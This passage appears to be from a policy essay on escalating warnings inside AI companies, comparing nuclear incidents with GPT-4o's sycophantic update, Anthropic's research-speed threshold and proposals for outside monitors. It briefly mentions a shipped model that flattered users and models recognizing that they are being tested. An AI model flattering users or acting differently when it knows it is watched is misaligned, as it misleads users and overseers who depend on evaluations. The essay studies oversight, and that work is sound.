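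Reporting an incident does not guarantee a response either. The NRC knew about the operators' error at Davis-Besse but did not warn other plants. METR has proposed that outside researchers investigate AI misbehaviour after an incident, and in July it set out the questions they should answer and the access they might need. Such investigations would help authorities learn more than they could from the company's own report.

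SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger. Large developers must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and give whoever files a report monthly updates on what the company has done about it. Under such a rule, Babcock & Wilcox would have had to tell its engineer each month that operators still had no new instructions. But the protection does not cover everyone who works on AI, and the danger must be very large, so the GPT-4o testers' feeling that something was off would not have qualified.

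Whistleblowing can also be slow. In the Hamaoka case, Japan's nuclear regulator suspended its review about ten months after a whistleblower contacted it.

Published dissent is faster. One day after METR published its assessment, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She worked at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence. Kwa had also published a view that some of his colleagues rejected. An institution where staff can disagree publicly is less likely to develop the false unanimity that witnesses described in UK pandemic planning, although nobody is required to respond to a blog post.

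| Warning | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock & Wilcox memo, February 1978 | No new instructions before the accident | 13 months |
| Testers' unease about GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI withdrew the update after seeing it in use | Four days from first release |
| METR's criticism of Anthropic's February report, May 2026 | Anthropic redefined its research threshold, for a different stated reason | About two months |
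| Anthropic's August estimate of almost double speed | Anthropic declared the threshold met | About three months |

The AI companies were faster in these cases, but they were mostly correcting products and statements they controlled. Even so, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters for biological weapons had been off for 11 months on 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). That is nearly as long as the memo went unheeded, although failing to notice a fault is different from ignoring a warning.

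Politicians reacted quickly to the evidence of faster research. By 20 November, California had announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and a revised federal bill had added a category for catastrophic risks from AI that builds better AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Neither the California proposals nor the federal bill has become law yet.

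### Why companies cannot act on every anomaly

Most odd results are mistakes, chance or harmless quirks. When Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that this was very unlikely if it meant doing all their work four times as fast. Such doubt is usually healthy, but it can lead people to dismiss a real change as noise. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, while METR estimated a speed-up of about two times.

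A company cannot stop work every time something looks wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose staff record 1,000 anomalies a year, of which five are serious. A first review catches four of the five but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 995 harmless ones, or about 50.

Flagged anomalies: 4 + (995 × 0.05) ≈ 54

Only about one flag in 13 is a real danger. If each flag delayed a release by a week, the delays would add up to 54 weeks a year. If one person instead spent two days investigating each flag, the work would take 108 working days a year, or roughly half of one employee's time. A company could manage that workload and still investigate every flag.

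### What a rule for escalation would contain

A workable rule would therefore require a little effort on many anomalies and a lot of effort on very few. The process would start with a dated record, a named person responsible and a deadline. If the deadline passed without a decision, the matter would automatically go to someone more senior, who could not also be in charge of the product's launch. This would have prevented the NRC from calling a problem "generic" and then leaving it open for years.

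The rule also needs to define which anomalies deserve a second look. A result could qualify if it contradicts an assumption that a safety argument depends on, as when a model recognizes that it is being tested. It could also qualify if no existing test would detect the suspected problem. In the GPT-4o case, no release test covered sycophancy, so good scores were no reason to ignore the testers. The reviewer should also ask what would have happened in less lucky circumstances, as the Babcock & Wilcox engineer did after Davis-Besse.

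The company should require stronger evidence for more drastic actions. It could delay an update for three days if two experienced testers raised concerns, but would need much stronger evidence to cancel a model. OpenAI made a good start by promising to let testers' judgement block a launch, but it does not specify in its account how many testers must object or who decides.

When a threshold is numerical, the company should consider the full range of plausible estimates. If the range includes the threshold, the company could begin the less burdensome safeguards at once and keep investigating before adopting the more burdensome ones. This rule would have let Anthropic start keeping fuller records of its research in August, without first settling whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2. A company could also decide in advance how often a model may recognize that it is being tested before the results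 stop counting as evidence of safety.

Finally, someone outside the team should re-examine a random sample of the anomalies that staff dismissed. If several are serious, the first review is too lax. If none are after many checks, the company has better grounds for ignoring similar results and can spend the time on other anomalies.
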